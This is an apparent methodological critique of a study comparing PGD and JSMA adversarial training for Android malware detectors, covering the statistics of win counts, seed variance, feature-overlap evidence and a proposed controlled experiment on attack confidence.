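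In the 24 comparisons at the bounds where the test attacks did the most damage, the gap between PGD and JSMA differs by no more than about 0.1 points between the two versions. The 17 lost wins therefore probably come from other bounds or from a change in how wins were counted, such as a new treatment of ties.

The older count is only weak evidence for JSMA, because its 240 cases are probably not independent. If they were, JSMA's 137 wins would be 2.2 standard deviations above half, which would be unlikely by chance. But each pair of detectors appears twice, once for each test attack. If the two tests always agreed, there would be only 120 independent cases, and the lead would shrink to 1.6 standard deviations. Neighbouring bounds are also likely to have the same winner, which weakens the evidence further.

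The revised count is exactly half, so it isn't a win for either attack.

The total also depends on which models the team chose to include. JSMA led in 11 of the 24 comparisons at the most damaging bounds, including all eight for the deep network but only one of eight for the SVM. A second model that behaved like the network would have given JSMA 19 wins out of 32, while one that behaved like the SVM would have given it 12. An even split across three arbitrary types of model is therefore little guide to what a defender using any one of them should do.

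### One run per setting

Each of these cases compares single training runs with fixed random seeds. Bostani and colleagues fixed the seeds, reasoning that they could not otherwise attribute a change in the F1 score to the perturbation bound.

With fixed seeds, however, chance still affects a comparison between PGD and JSMA. A seed can give both runs the same initial weights and order of training data, but the two attacks produce different examples, so the weights differ from the first training step on. With another seed, either run might have had a different result, and which run performed better might have changed.

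The size of the test set also adds some uncertainty. When robust accuracy is near 50%, testing on 1,000 apps gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points for one detector and about 2.2 for the difference between two, if each is tested on its own random sample. This casts doubt on the deep network's smaller leads on RAMDA features, but not on the SVM's 50-point gaps on DREBIN features. Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty, which can't be estimated from single runs.

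Repeating every run would have taken a lot of compute, but repeating a few at selected bounds would have shown how large a difference has to be to exceed the normal variation between runs.

### Overlap with the attacker's features

Bostani and colleagues' other explanation is that training works when it alters the features attackers will later alter. This does not depend on confidence. A JSMA example could be more useful than a PGD example because it contains more relevant changes, even though the model misclassifies it with less confidence.

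Their evidence is a set of joint feature-importance plots. The horizontal axis shows how often training altered a feature, and the vertical axis shows how often a test attack did. Contour lines show where the features are concentrated. A concentration near the top right means training and the attack often changed the same features.

Four plots show deep networks on RAMDA features, trained on EvadeDroid or JSMA and attacked at test time with PK-Greedy or EvadeDroid. All four show some overlap near the top right.

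The plots leave out PGD, so they cannot show that JSMA's examples overlapped more with the attacks than PGD's did. They also leave out the SVM and the DREBIN features, where PGD and JSMA differed most. Without a baseline, it is hard to tell how much overlap to expect by chance. RAMDA has only 379 features, and any two attacks will often add the same ones, because some features are easy to insert and missing from most malware.

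A large overlap could even be a bad sign. PK-Greedy attacks the finished detector by changing features that can still make an app look benign, so the features it changes often may be ones that training failed to correct.

### Similarity between JSMA and PK-Greedy

JSMA may have had an advantage in the PK-Greedy tests because the two attacks choose features in similar ways. According to *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, PK-Greedy first collects pieces of code from benign apps, looking for the 500 features that count most strongly as benign. It ranks the pieces by how much their new features would lower the attacked app's malware score, then adds them in that order until the detector labels the app benign or the app reaches a confidence the attacker has chosen. JSMA also starts with the most useful change and stops at the first misclassification.

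The main difference between PK-Greedy and JSMA is that each piece of code PK-Greedy adds brings other features with it, such as those of the functions the code calls. These side effects can make the app look more malicious or more benign. PK-Greedy also ranks its pieces of code once for each app, while JSMA recalculates the gradient after every change.

If this similarity explained JSMA's success with deep networks, JSMA's lead over PGD should be larger against PK-Greedy than against EvadeDroid, which does not use gradients. Bostani and colleagues found the opposite in three of four cases. On DREBIN features at ε = 80, JSMA led by 9.9 points against PK-Greedy and 21.3 against EvadeDroid. On RAMDA features, its lead was only one to two points larger against EvadeDroid at both bounds. The exception was DREBIN features at ε = 50, where JSMA led by 26.7 points against PK-Greedy and 20.8 against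 EvadeDroid.

The SVM is an even clearer counterexample. On DREBIN features, JSMA training improved its robust accuracy against PK-Greedy by only 0.4 points at each of the two most damaging bounds, even though JSMA and PK-Greedy should be most alike on a linear model, where both rank changes by fixed weights.

One possible reason is that training on JSMA examples corrects only a few weights at a time. With 10,000 features, an attacker who loses the most useful ones has many others to choose from. RAMDA has far fewer features, and JSMA training did improve the SVM's robustness there, by 35 to 59 points against PK-Greedy. If so, the number of features that training covers would matter more than confidence or similarity to the test attack. Bostani and colleagues did not measure that coverage.

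### Adapting the test to each detector

Any explanation also depends on the tests having measured real differences in robustness. A detector can look robust because the test attack is poorly suited to it, and PGD training and JSMA training may leave detectors with different weaknesses.

Tramèr and colleagues studied this problem in thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of the original papers had used adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence. The team still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen well below the published figures using only known techniques, though no single attack would have worked on all of them.

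One defence replaced a network's usual activation function with one that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer. Small changes to the input then make the output jump, so an attack can no longer use the gradient to decide how to change the input. For cases like this, Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying attacks that only query the model, which can succeed where gradient attacks fail.

PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid both respond to the detector they attack, so the Android tests were adaptive in a limited sense. But PK-Greedy was built for linear SVMs. In a deep network, the effect of one feature depends on which others are present, so PK-Greedy's initial ranking of features can become outdated as it adds code. Its results on RAMDA features suggest that it misses weaknesses in networks. With no bound, the original network still caught 8.3% of the malware altered by PK-Greedy, but only 0.6%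 of the malware altered by EvadeDroid. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two attacks can make different changes.

The choice of test attack can also alter the ranking of two hardened detectors. In the σ-binary study, single-feature PGD made the network trained on a mixture of attacks look 47 points more robust than the one trained on rounded FGSM. Under σ-binary, the gap was only 3 points. It widened again when σ-binary could change at most ten features, with attack success rates of 23.32% and 51.35%. Comparing PGD and JSMA training therefore requires several test attacks and several limits on the attacker.

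### A controlled test of confidence

A cleaner experiment would use one attack and vary only when it stops. At each step, the attack would add the absent feature that most increases the score margin, and it would stop once the margin reached a chosen value κ or it had made ε changes. Setting κ to zero would give an attack much like JSMA, and removing the κ limit would give one much like single-feature PGD. Every version would have the same perturbation bound and could change the same features, and none would need rounding.

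The two attack settings in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* provide a model for this. The low-confidence attack stopped as soon as the detector labelled the app benign. The high-confidence attack continued until the app's score fell within the middle half of the scores of real benign apps. The study used these settings to test detectors, but a defender could use them to train one. The early-stopped PGD of Zhang and colleagues already does much the same for images. Tying κ to the scores of benign apps would also make confidence comparable between models whose scores have different scales. The experimenter would have to recalculate κ as the model's scores changed during training.

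Testing four values of κ with three model types, two feature sets and five seeds would require 120 detectors at a single bound, a quarter of the number in the main PGD and JSMA experiment. Using the same five seeds for every value of κ would let the experimenter compare matching runs and estimate how much the results vary by chance.

A higher κ usually means both more changes and more confidence, so a second comparison would have to hold the number of changes constant. In the invented linear detector, the malicious app starts with a score of 3.3. Adding the benign features with weights −2, −1.5, −1 and −1 lowers the score to −2.2, while adding those with weights −1.5, −1, −1 and −0.5 lowers it to −0.7. Both versions evade detection with four changes, but the first has higher confidence.

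These two versions still contain different features. No experiment can avoid this entirely, because a given model assigns each feature vector one score, so changing the confidence means changing the example. But the experimenter could pick at random among many examples with the same number of changes and similar confidence, so that no particular features always went with high confidence.

Each detector should then be tested against PK-Greedy, EvadeDroid and at least one attack tuned to that type of model. A malicious app would count as robustly detected only if the detector still flagged it after every attack. Setting every detector's threshold to flag the same share of benign apps, such as 1%, would prevent a model from looking robust just by labeling almost everything malware.

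If robustness changed with confidence while the number of changed features stayed the same, that would be good evidence that confidence is a cause. If robustness changed only when the number of changed features did, the better explanation would be how much of the feature space the training examples cover. The results might also still differ by type of model, with deep networks doing best at a low κ and SVMs at a high one. If all values of κ gave similar results, the differences between PGD and JSMA would have to come from something else, such as rounding or the reliability of the search.
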